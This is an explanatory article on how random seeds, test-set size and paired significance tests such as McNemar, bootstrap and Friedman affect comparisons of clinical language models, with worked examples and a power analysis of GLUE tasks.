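Two runs with the same overall score can still perform differently on particular groups of patients. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, trained models on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital database, to predict death in hospital and recognize 25 conditions. They used 1,000 pairs of seeds, each with one seed for the starting weights and one for the order of the examples. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who doesn't.

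One study kept only the seeds that produced models with an overall validation AUC within 0.01 of the best. A developer would have had little reason to prefer one of these models to another. But on the test set, the gaps between their scores for men and women, and for patients of different ethnic groups, varied widely from seed to seed, so one model might seem to treat two groups alike while another seemed biased against one of them.

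The variation was largest for the smallest groups. The test set for predicting death had 1,860 white patients, 226 Black patients, 84 Hispanic patients and 49 Asian patients. To test whether size was the reason, Amir and colleagues reduced every group to the size of the smallest and repeated the analysis. The scores for the large groups became just as unstable. They also found that a seed with small gaps on the validation set was little or no more likely to have small gaps on the test set. Much of the apparent difference in fairness between seeds therefore came from having too few patients to measure it, and picking the seed that looks fairest would not reliably give a fairer model.

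### Pretraining seeds

All the runs described so far started from a fixed pretrained model. Pretraining also involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the whole network and the order of the text. Repeating it takes far more computation than repeating those runs, so a released clinical model usually comes from a single pretraining run.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artifact (one particular set of trained weights) and the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the 25 models several times. Each pretraining run took about 1,700 processor-hours on Google's specialized chips.

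The pretraining seed had a modest effect on ordinary test data. On MNLI, a large inference task, two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model agreed on 93.6 percent of examples, and runs from two different pretrained models agreed on 90.1 percent. The effect was much larger on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words instead of meaning. Accuracy on its hardest part varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

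*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a more extreme result from a synthetic experiment. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds and had almost the same pretraining error. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within one region of the world, and tested it on angles that combined cities from two regions. Accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed generally mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Most models did well on new examples from within a region, including those that failed across regions. An artificial task with tiny models can't show how large the effect is for clinical models,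 but the finding is consistent with the HANS result. Pretraining seeds may matter most when the test data differ from the training data, as they do when a model is used at another hospital.

Pretraining was more stable in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which examined ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on general multiple-choice tests was much the same from seed to seed, and only two of the 50 runs were abnormal. Individual answers were less stable, with a kappa between seeds of only about 0.5. For models with 1.3 billion weights, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds, even when the order of the training text was fixed, although accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag, was relatively steady. The effect of the seed seems to depend heavily on the test.

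This limits what a comparison of two released clinical models can establish. Alsentzer and colleagues' clinical model scored two points higher than BioBERT on MedNLI. Fine-tuning both models with many seeds would show whether the clinical model's weights are really better for this task, which is all a hospital choosing between the two needs to know. It would not show that adding hospital notes to the pretraining data improves models in general, because a second pretraining run of either model might have scored a point higher or lower. A later section covers a re-analysis that estimated such seed effects for biomedical BERT models.

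Because domain-adaptive pretraining starts from an existing general model, researchers can compare each medical model with its own starting point. Sellam and colleagues did this with a different kind of extra training, on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, which was meant to weaken the model's association between occupations and gender. The association, measured as a correlation, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among the 25 original models and from about 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. Someone who compared one original model with an unrelated model that had received the extra training could easily have concluded that the training did nothing or made things worse. Comparing each model with its own retrained version showed an average reduction of 0.16, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

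Few teams have the computing resources for 25 pretraining runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its experiments because one set of them alone processed about a trillion tokens. The researchers used three seeds only for the configuration their conclusions most depended on. One measure, word-for-word text retrieval, improved with two seeds and got slightly worse with the third.

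### What chance alone can produce

Suppose the seed standard deviation is one point, which is typical of the figures above for small tasks, and scores follow a bell curve. Two teams each fine-tune the same pretrained model once, differing only in the seed. The variances add, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points. A one-point lead is 0.71 standard deviations, so the first team's model will beat the second's by at least a point 24 percent of the time. The chance that either model leads by at least a point is 48 percent.

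Averaging over several runs reduces the problem. If each team reports the mean of five runs, chance alone gives a particular team a lead of at least one point about 6 percent of the time. A later section gives the number of runs needed to detect gains of different sizes.

Reporting the best run makes the problem worse. The chance that all n runs fall below a given score is the chance that one run does, raised to the nth power, so the best score tends to rise as n grows. With five runs, the best score has about an even chance of exceeding the level that a single run falls below 87% of the time, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, that level is 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

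| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average run, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |

When Mosbach and colleagues used their improved settings, the best of 25 runs scored 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on RTE and 1.8 above it on both MRPC and CoLA.

The comparison is especially unfair when a paper reports the best of several runs for its own model and a single run for the competitor. If the models are identical and the new one is run five times, its best score will be higher than the competitor's five times out of six. If the standard deviation across seeds is one point, its best score will be at least a point higher 55 percent of the time. Developers can do this unintentionally, for example by trying several settings on their own model and copying the competitor's score from an earlier paper.

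Reporting only the best run can also hide failures. With the original settings, Mosbach and colleagues' best RTE run scored 67.5, but the mean of the 25 runs was 50.9, below the 53 percent a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

Because a hospital will use only one model, it is sensible to train several and keep the best, as long as the developer picks the run using the validation set, reports its score on a separate test set, and gives every model the same number of tries. If the developer picks the run using the test set, the score is too high. On a small test set, most of the differences between runs can come from chance differences in their answers to those particular examples, so the best run may lose nearly all of its lead on new patients.

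### Reporting several runs

If five runs score 84.1, 85.0, 85.3, 86.2 and 86.9, their mean is 85.5. The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root, which gives √(4.70 / 4), or 1.1 points. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or 0.5 points here.

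More runs make the standard error smaller, but the standard deviation stays about the same because it reflects how much training varies from run to run. With only five runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean uses 2.78 times the standard error instead of the usual 1.96, and extends 1.3 points either side of it.

A paper could therefore print these same results as 85.5 ± 1.1, 85.5 ± 0.5 or 85.5 ± 1.3. Unless it explains the symbol, readers can't tell whether a competing model's score of 86.2 is well within the uncertainty or well outside it. The label can also be wrong. Bui and colleagues call their measure of spread "variance", but their formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations. Readers who took the label literally would convert the 16.7 for RTE into a standard deviation of 4.1 points, a quarter of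 the true figure.

Standard deviations from very few runs are unreliable and more often too low than too high. With three runs, the calculated value falls below the true one 63 percent of the time. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 1.0, the true value could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8.

A report should also state which random choices varied. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), a study of models trained on genetic sequences, reports fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds in separate tables, so readers can see which seeds produced each spread. Reusing the same fine-tuning seeds for every model can also help. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares three closely related models on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks with two seeds. Changing the seed raised all three average scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points, more than any gap between the models. Comparing models run with different seeds would therefore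 have mostly measured the effect of the seed. Even with matched seeds, the two weaker models swapped ranks from one seed to the other.

Many papers don't report enough to judge how much their scores depend on the random seed. Bui and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of 85 language-processing papers, which found that more than half used seeds in questionable ways and 24 relied on a single fixed seed.

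Seeds and test examples both add uncertainty, so an interval that accounts for only one of them can make a result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both in each bootstrap round. They applied it to two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 pretrained models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. One method seemed better by 0.06 on their correlation measure. This advantage reversed in 0.5 percent of the samples when they resampled only the seeds, 5.3 percent when they resampled only the occupations, and 13.2 percent when they resampled both.

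That calculation requires each run's answer to each test example, so a table of means is not enough. Publishing every run, ideally with its individual answers, takes little extra work once the training is done. Readers can then calculate whichever summary they need and see patterns that would be lost in a summary. The mean of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three scores is 73.8, but no run scored close to that, because two did well and one did badly. Publishing every run also discourages researchers from quietly dropping failed ones. Researchers who do exclude failures can set the rule in advance, such as excluding any run that scores no better than always giving the most common answer, and report how many runs it removed.

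## If two confidence intervals overlap, can one model still be better?

Yes, a direct test of the difference between two published scores can detect a gap even when their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, especially if both models answered the same test questions. Readers often put the gap down to chance whenever the intervals overlap, but that rule is too strict.

### Where the overlap rule goes wrong

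Suppose two models have scores with the same standard error, s, on separate sets of test examples. Each 95 percent interval extends 1.96s either side of its score, so the intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92s apart. The variances of the two scores add, so the difference between them has a standard error of 1.41s, and its 95 percent interval excludes zero once the scores are more than 2.77s apart. For scores near 85 percent on 1,422 examples each, a gap of more than 2.6 points is therefore statistically significant, even though the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.7 points.

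*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives an example of two intervals that overlap, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, even though the test of the difference gives p = 0.03. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. If two 95 percent intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant.

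If two independent scores have the same standard error, s, they differ significantly at the 5 percent level when they are more than 2.77s apart. The intervals that match this test extend half that distance, 1.39s, either side of each score, which makes them 83 percent intervals. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, point to almost the same figure, 84 percent. In one set of 10,000 simulations with no real difference, 95 percent intervals overlapped 99.5 percent of the time, so counting a difference only when the intervals didn't overlap gave a false positive in about 0.5 percent of cases instead of the intended 5 percent.

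Most clinical comparisons test both models on the same examples, which makes the rule worse still, because a harder test set lowers both scores together. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term, the covariance, measures how far the two scores move together. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an analysis that leaves this term out counts the variation between easy and hard items twice.

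### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test puts this into practice. It ignores the examples that both models get right and those that both get wrong, because they don't help to tell the models apart. The remaining examples, which only one model gets right, are called discordant. If the models were equally good, each discordant example would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact form of the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With b discordant examples in favour of one model and c in favour of the other, a good approximation for large counts is

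z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and p is below 0.05 when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

On a test set of 1,422 examples, the size of MedNLI, one model could get 1,209 right (85.0 percent) and another 1,237 (87.0 percent). Their separate confidence intervals, 83.2 to 86.9 percent and 85.2 to 88.7 percent, overlap. Whether the results show that the second model is better depends on how many examples only one of the two models gets right. The table shows two possibilities for that number, along with a case where one model leads by two records on a test set of 104.

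| Test examples | Discordant examples | Split | Lead, in points | 95 percent interval for the lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,422 | 142 | 85 to 57 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.6 | 0.02 |
| 1,422 | 356 | 192 to 164 | 2.0 | −0.6 to 4.6 | 0.14 |
| 104 | 10 | 6 to 4 | 1.9 | −4.0 to 7.9 | 0.75 |

The intervals use the standard error of the lead, √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is the number of test examples. This formula appears in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image classifiers for gastrointestinal disease.

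If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, about 343 of the 1,422 examples would be discordant. The second row is close to that number, so pairing doesn't reduce the standard error there. In the first row the models make many of the same mistakes, so pairing reduces the standard error from 1.3 to 0.8 points.

Two published scores are therefore not enough to run the test. Alsentzer and colleagues' clinical model got about 27 more MedNLI pairs right than BioBERT. That lead is significant if the models had about 175 discordant pairs or fewer. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have had about 425, and the lead would not be significant. The scores alone don't show which case is closer to the truth. Even with the right count, the test would somewhat overstate the significance, because MedNLI's pairs come in groups of three that share a sentence.

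On the 104 smoking records, a two-record lead doesn't show which model is better. The interval in the last row runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better for the leading model. Even if that model wins every record on which the two differ, its lead must reach six records, or 5.8 points, to be significant, since six coin flips all land the same way 3 percent of the time and five do so 6 percent of the time.

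When two models agree on most test items, even a tiny lead can be convincing. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026), one method of combining image models beat another by 0.36 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That lead was smaller than the full width of the better method's confidence interval, 0.38 points. But the better method got 58 images right that the other missed, compared with 22 the other way round, and the p-value was 0.00007.

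*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) compared 19 models that read a patient's description of symptoms and choose one of five medical specialties. On 546 test narratives, Google's Gemini scored 90.3 percent (confidence interval 87.5 to 92.5) and xAI's Grok 88.3 percent (85.3 to 90.7). Each interval contains the other model's score. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 narratives, and the reverse was true on 6. These counts give p = 0.035 before correcting for the paper's other tests.

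Ali and colleagues also compared XLM-RoBERTa, their best fine-tuned language model, with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that needs much less computation. The language model led by 1.3 points, with 38 discordant narratives in its favor and 31 against (p = 0.47). They call the two "statistically indistinguishable" and recommend the support vector machine as a defensible alternative. By the formula above, the interval for the language model's lead runs from −1.7 to 4.3 points, so the result is compatible with no difference but also with a lead of 4 points. A claim that two models are practically equal needs a separate test. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* sets a margin of 3 points and accepts equality only if the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely within it. For this pair, that interval runs from −1.2 to 3.8 points, so the two models would fail the test.

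### Paired tests for F1

McNemar's test applies only when each answer is scored right or wrong. F1 is calculated from counts pooled over the whole test set rather than averaged over single notes, so researchers compare F1 scores with a paired bootstrap or permutation test instead.

The paired bootstrap works like the single-score bootstrap, except that each round scores both models on the same resampled notes and records the difference between their F1 scores. The confidence interval is the range covering the middle 95 percent of these differences.

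The toy test set of five notes from the section on test examples shows why both models must be scored on the same resample. The model in that section had an F1 of 76.9. Suppose a second model gives the same output, except that it avoids the false alarm in note B and finds one of the three entities in note C. Its F1 is 84.6, a lead of 7.7 points. In a resample with two copies of note A and none of C, the models score 90.3 and 93.3. In a resample with two copies of C and none of A, they score 57.1 and 72.7. Between the two resamples, the first model's score changes by 33.2 points and the second's by 20.6, but the lead changes by only 12.6, from 3.0 to 15.6.

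The permutation test starts from the assumption that the two models are interchangeable:

1. Compute the observed difference in F1.
2. For each note, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two models' outputs for that note.
3. Recompute both F1 scores and the difference.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

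In the toy example, only notes B and C matter, because the two models' outputs on the others are identical. Swapping or not swapping the outputs on these two notes gives four equally likely outcomes. Two of them have a gap as large as 7.7 points, so p is 0.5. For accuracy, the permutation test gives the same answer as the exact McNemar test, because swapping changes the gap only on examples where one model is right and the other is wrong.

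Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 28 model configurations on 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA. Thirteen were decision models, which choose among fixed options and give each a probability. The team computed a paired interval for each difference in accuracy by resampling the questions 10,000 times, keeping all the models' answers to a question together.

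Two of those models, JEV and Luna Decisions, scored 88.3 and 89.1 percent. JEV alone was correct on 60 questions, and Luna Decisions alone was correct on 70. The difference was −0.79 points, with a confidence interval from −2.51 to 0.94. If the models had answered separate sets of 1,273 questions, the interval would have extended about 2.5 points either side instead of 1.7. Testing both models on the same questions narrowed the interval about as much as doubling the number of questions would have, but the result is still too uncertain to show which model is better.

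### New patients or new training runs

All of these tests treat the two trained models as fixed and estimate how the comparison would turn out on other examples. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a study of ways to prompt language models, resamples questions in its bootstrap because its results are meant to generalize to other questions. A hospital choosing between two trained models needs results that generalize to other patients, so resampling notes or patients is suitable. A claim that pretraining on clinical text produces better models also has to hold when someone trains the models again.

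A test on one training run of each system can't show that one system is better than the other. Jarmak cites a 2018 study in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26 percent of comparisons. The trained models in those comparisons did differ, but the difference came from the training run.

Several recent papers report confidence intervals that don't include the variation between runs of the same system. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), for example, reports a macro-F1 gain of 1.2 points on a text-classification task, with a paired bootstrap interval of 0.2 to 2.2. These figures came from a second run of the system, and they differed from the paper's main results by up to 1.8 points because the classifier doesn't always give the same answers.

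*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) fine-tuned each model with four seeds but ran its McNemar and bootstrap tests on the predictions from only one. On one dataset, three of one method's four runs failed to train properly, while all four runs of the other method succeeded. The test compared the first method's only successful run with one run of the other and found no significant difference. Because it left out the three failed runs, this result is little evidence of how the first method usually performs.

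Some confidence intervals measure only how much a model's score varies when it is rerun on the same test data, and leave out sampling error. *SynthEHR-eviction* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that find mentions of eviction in patient notes. It ran each model five times, computed an interval from the five scores, and compared them with a baseline's five scores in a t-test. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 76.1 on one set of notes, with an interval of 75.7 to 76.4. The study has 616 expert-labelled test notes in total, so sampling error alone would extend the interval more than 3 points either side of the score.

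In *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed two kinds of uncertainty: variation between training runs and variation between samples of notes. They compared a fine-tuned clinical BERT with Llama 2, a general model, at deciding from a note whether an epilepsy patient had been free of seizures. They trained the BERT model with five seeds. Llama 2 gave the same answers every time, so they drew 15 bootstrap samples of 100 notes and scored it on each. They then compared the 5 scores with the 15 using a rank test.

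The BERT scores vary because of training and the Llama scores because of the choice of notes, so the rank test compares two different kinds of spread. It also treats bootstrap samples as independent observations. A researcher could draw 1,500 of them, which would make p tiny without adding any patients. On 100 notes by neurologists who didn't specialize in epilepsy, Llama 2 had a median accuracy of 76 percent and BERT 67, and the rank test gave p = 0.005. If those were the two models' scores on all 100 notes, McNemar's test would reach significance only if there were 17 or fewer notes that just one model got right. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 41 such notes.

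The same experiment can lead to different conclusions depending on whether the unit of analysis is the test case or the seed. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) compared two versions of a model that classifies video frames from inside the gut. A paired test on the frames, combined over six seeds, was highly significant (z = −8.2), but the bootstrap interval for the average difference across the seeds ran from −0.005 to 0.032, which includes zero. The paper reports both results and concludes that the improvement is not clearly different from zero.

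### Adding the two kinds of variance

To allow for new patients and new training runs together, a researcher can add the variances. If each model has k training runs, then approximately

variance of the difference = (seed variance of A + seed variance of B) / k + test-set variance

In the earlier example, one model led by 2.0 points on 1,422 examples, 142 of them discordant. The test-set part of the standard error was 0.84 points, so its variance is 0.70. This example assumes that each model's seed standard deviation is one point.

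| Runs per model | Standard error of the difference | p for a 2.0-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The lead was significant at p = 0.02 when the test left out variation between seeds, but with that variation included and only one run per model, it isn't. Adding the test-set and seed parts slightly overstates the uncertainty, because an answer that changes from run to run counts in both. On the 104 smoking records, by contrast, most of the uncertainty comes from the test set. That part is about 3 points, so training each model 20 times instead of once would reduce the total only from 3.3 to 3.0.

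A bootstrap can resample both sources at once, as Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap does:

1. Train each model with several seeds and record every run's output on every test example.
2. Draw as many runs of each model as there are, with replacement.
3. Draw a new set of test examples, with replacement, and use it for all the runs.
4. Score the drawn runs on the drawn examples, average the scores for each model, and subtract.
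5. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent of the differences.

The method needs more than a few runs, because resampling understates the standard error of the average by about 11 percent with five runs and 18 percent with three.

A simpler option is to average the runs for each test item and do one paired test on the averages. Jarmak did this after one coding system led another by 0.054 in a single run on five tasks. After three runs of each system, the lead was 0.0035, with an interval of −0.0005 to 0.0074. Most of the original gap came from one task, where a lead of 0.3 fell to zero. Averaging makes the comparison steadier, but the test still generalizes over tasks and treats the average of these particular runs as fixed.

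### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

Researchers with few labelled notes often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts (folds), train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. This gives ten scores per model, but a t-test on the ten differences between two models' scores can be misleading.

The t-test assumes ten independent experiments, but any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts, or 89 percent of their examples. An unusual set of training notes therefore affects nearly all the scores, and the test too often finds differences that aren't real. A common correction replaces 1/10 in the variance of the average with 1/10 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the size of a test fold relative to its training set. This makes the standard error 1.45 times as large. Repeating the whole procedure with new splits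 produces more scores but adds no new patients.

Ali and colleagues used reasoning similar to the overlap rule to compare their older classifiers, which raises the same problem. They split the same 2,730 narratives five times, using a new seed each time, into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. The support vector machine averaged 84.0 percent and logistic regression 83.2. They judged the two comparable because the 0.8-point gap was smaller than either model's standard deviation (1.6 and 2.0). If both classifiers used the same five splits, the relevant spread is that of the five differences between their scores, which could be much smaller. The paper doesn't report that spread.

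### A strict protocol for small gains

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a protocol for researchers who can afford only a few training runs. It has three steps:

1. For each seed, train the old and new versions of a model under identical conditions and subtract their scores.
2. Bootstrap the differences to get an interval for the average gain, with an adjustment for skew.
3. Run a sign-flip test. Give each difference a random plus or minus sign, recompute the average, and repeat. The p-value is the share of averages at least as far from zero as the real one.

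Du allows a claim of improvement only if the confidence interval for the gain lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05. The experiments used three seeds to test six changes to image and news classifiers, each meant to add between half a point and two points. The average gains were 0.6 to 1.8 points, and five of the six intervals lay above zero, but the protocol accepted none of the changes as improvements. On news headlines, one change added 1.03 points, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.20, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. An ordinary t-test that ignored the pairing gave p = 0.003.

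The protocol could not have accepted any gain, however large. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns. Two of them, all plus and all minus, are always at least as extreme as the observed result, so p can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) notes the same floor for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common rank-based alternative, and relies on other measures for its conclusions. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds. With five, however, the lowest possible p is 2/32, or 0.063, so the protocol needs at least six.

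By contrast, the interval is too lenient with only three seeds. If all three differences are positive, every resample has a positive average, so the interval lies above zero. Even with no true difference, all three have the same sign a quarter of the time, so the interval excludes zero at least that often. Du's strictness therefore comes entirely from the sign-flip test.

Du checked for false alarms by comparing a model with an identical copy trained on the same seeds. Every difference was exactly zero, so the check couldn't show how often seed variance alone would pass the protocol as a gain. Training the two copies on different seeds would have tested that. Du calls the protocol a guardrail against over-claiming, and it does prevent false claims of improvement. But it also rejects real gains, so a result of "not significant" doesn't show that there was no gain.

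### Comparisons across several datasets

Papers on clinical models usually report several tasks. A model that leads by a point on each may have a real advantage even if no single lead is statistically significant. Krishnamachari repeats Demšar's 2006 advice to use a Friedman test in such cases, followed by a Nemenyi test, instead of a separate t-test for each dataset.

The Friedman test ranks the models on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. Here is an invented example with three models and five datasets.

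| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average rank | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

With k models, N datasets and average ranks R, the Friedman statistic is

12N / (k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4)

which is 6.4 here and gives p of about 0.04. At least one model seems to differ from the others. The Nemenyi test then finds which pairs differ. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)), where q is 2.34 for three models. The threshold here is 1.48. Model A beats model C, with a gap of 1.6, but the test can't separate A from B, although A ranked higher on four of the five datasets.

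The simplest test for two models counts the datasets on which each one wins. If a medical model beats a general one on all five datasets, the two-sided p-value is 0.063, the same as for winning on all five random seeds.

Ranks avoid equating a point of accuracy on one task with a point of F1 on another, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 10. The test also assumes that the datasets are independent, which is doubtful when several contain notes from the same hospital database.

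### Correcting for many tests

If there are no true differences and a paper runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which is simple but strict. Holm's version is less strict and protects equally well against false positives. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, Holm's version raises it to match.

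Ali and colleagues ran four McNemar tests and corrected for multiple testing by multiplying the smallest p-value by four and the next smallest by three. The p-value for the support vector machine's lead over Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network, rose from 0.001 to 0.004. The p-value for Gemini's lead over Grok rose from 0.035 to 0.104, so that lead was no longer significant. Their paired bootstrap interval for Gemini's lead, 0.4 to 3.9 points, excludes zero because they didn't adjust it for the other tests.

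Whether Gemini's lead counts as significant depends on what else the paper tested. If Ali and colleagues had planned only that comparison, 0.035 would have been the right p-value. But Gemini and Grok had the highest and lowest scores of the five large language models, which can be paired in ten ways. Choosing the widest gap after seeing the scores is like running all ten tests, so a correction for four is probably too weak.

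Freyer and colleagues chose which models to compare without regard to their rankings. They compared every decision model with every generative model and every other decision model, a total of 273 pairs, and 243 of the differences remained statistically significant after Holm's correction. Most were far larger than one percentage point, since accuracy ranged from 68 to 97 percent. They also ran three separate tests of how accuracy changed when a generative model put more effort into reasoning. It changed by 1.0, −0.9 and 1.3 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.068 each time.

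The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Holm's. It limits the expected share of false findings among those a paper reports as significant, whereas Holm's limits the chance of even one. Krishnamachari recommends it for papers that run many tests and report which of them succeeded. It works well when searching for promising models across dozens of tasks. For a single central claim that clinical pretraining helps, it is safer to name one main comparison before seeing any results.

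## How large must a study be to detect a gain of one or two points?

If two models differ on a tenth of the test examples, a study needs about 7,800 examples to detect a true one-point gain reliably, and about 1,950 to detect a two-point gain. The 154 test cases of DiaMed, the French diagnosis task, are enough to detect only gains of about 7 points or more.

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

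Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80 percent.

The sample size calculation gives each test example a value of +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 otherwise. The average value is the new model's lead. If the true gain is g and the share of discordant examples (those that only one model gets right) is d, the squared values average d, so the variance for one example is d − g². The standard error of the lead on n examples is then √((d − g²) / n).

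A lead is significant at the 5 percent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain were exactly that large, about half of all studies would observe a smaller lead and miss it. For 80 percent of studies to succeed, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 (7.85 before rounding) and rearranging gives

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) traces the formula to 1968 work on paired yes-or-no data. The table shows how many test examples the formula requires.

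| Discordant examples | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10 percent | 7,800 | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20 percent | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |

A study needs four times as many examples to detect a gain half as large. The number needed is also proportional to the share of discordant examples, those that only one of the two models gets right. If 10 percent of examples are discordant, the smallest detectable difference is 8.4 points on the 104 smoking records, 7.0 points on DiaMed and 2.3 points on MedNLI's 1,422 sentence pairs.

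A test set's minimum detectable difference depends on which models are compared, because d differs between pairs. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about its own comparisons of video question-answering systems. Some pairs of systems disagreed on only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of questions, so a 3.0-point gain within such a pair was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that disagreed more often.

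An observed lead can be statistically significant if it is only about 70 percent as large as the minimum detectable difference. A study will therefore sometimes detect a true gain smaller than that minimum. If the true gain is half the minimum, the study will detect it about 29 percent of the time.

### Card and colleagues' simulations

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, brought this kind of analysis to language processing, where researchers had largely ignored power. They estimate it by simulation:

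1. Choose the size of the test set, the true gain and the share of examples on which the models will differ.
2. Draw an imaginary test set with those properties.
3. Run the planned significance test on it.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that find a significant difference in the right direction.

In the worked example, a new model is two points more accurate than an old one, and the two differ on 10 percent of examples. Each simulated example therefore has a 6 percent chance that only the new model gets it right and a 4 percent chance that only the old one does. With 500 examples, McNemar's test was significant in about 25 percent of simulations. With 2,000, it was significant in nearly 80 percent, in line with the formula.

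Simulation takes more work than the formula, but it isn't limited to accuracy. For an F1 score on clinical notes, a researcher can simulate whole notes and apply a paired bootstrap or permutation test. Card and colleagues did something similar for BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human translations. They found that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75 percent power to detect a one-point difference.

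They then asked whether the tasks in GLUE, the general English collection, were large enough to detect the gains researchers were claiming. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and compared the average claimed gain on each task with the minimum detectable difference against the best model at the time.

| GLUE task | Test examples | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed gain |
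|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (inference) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched version (inference) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

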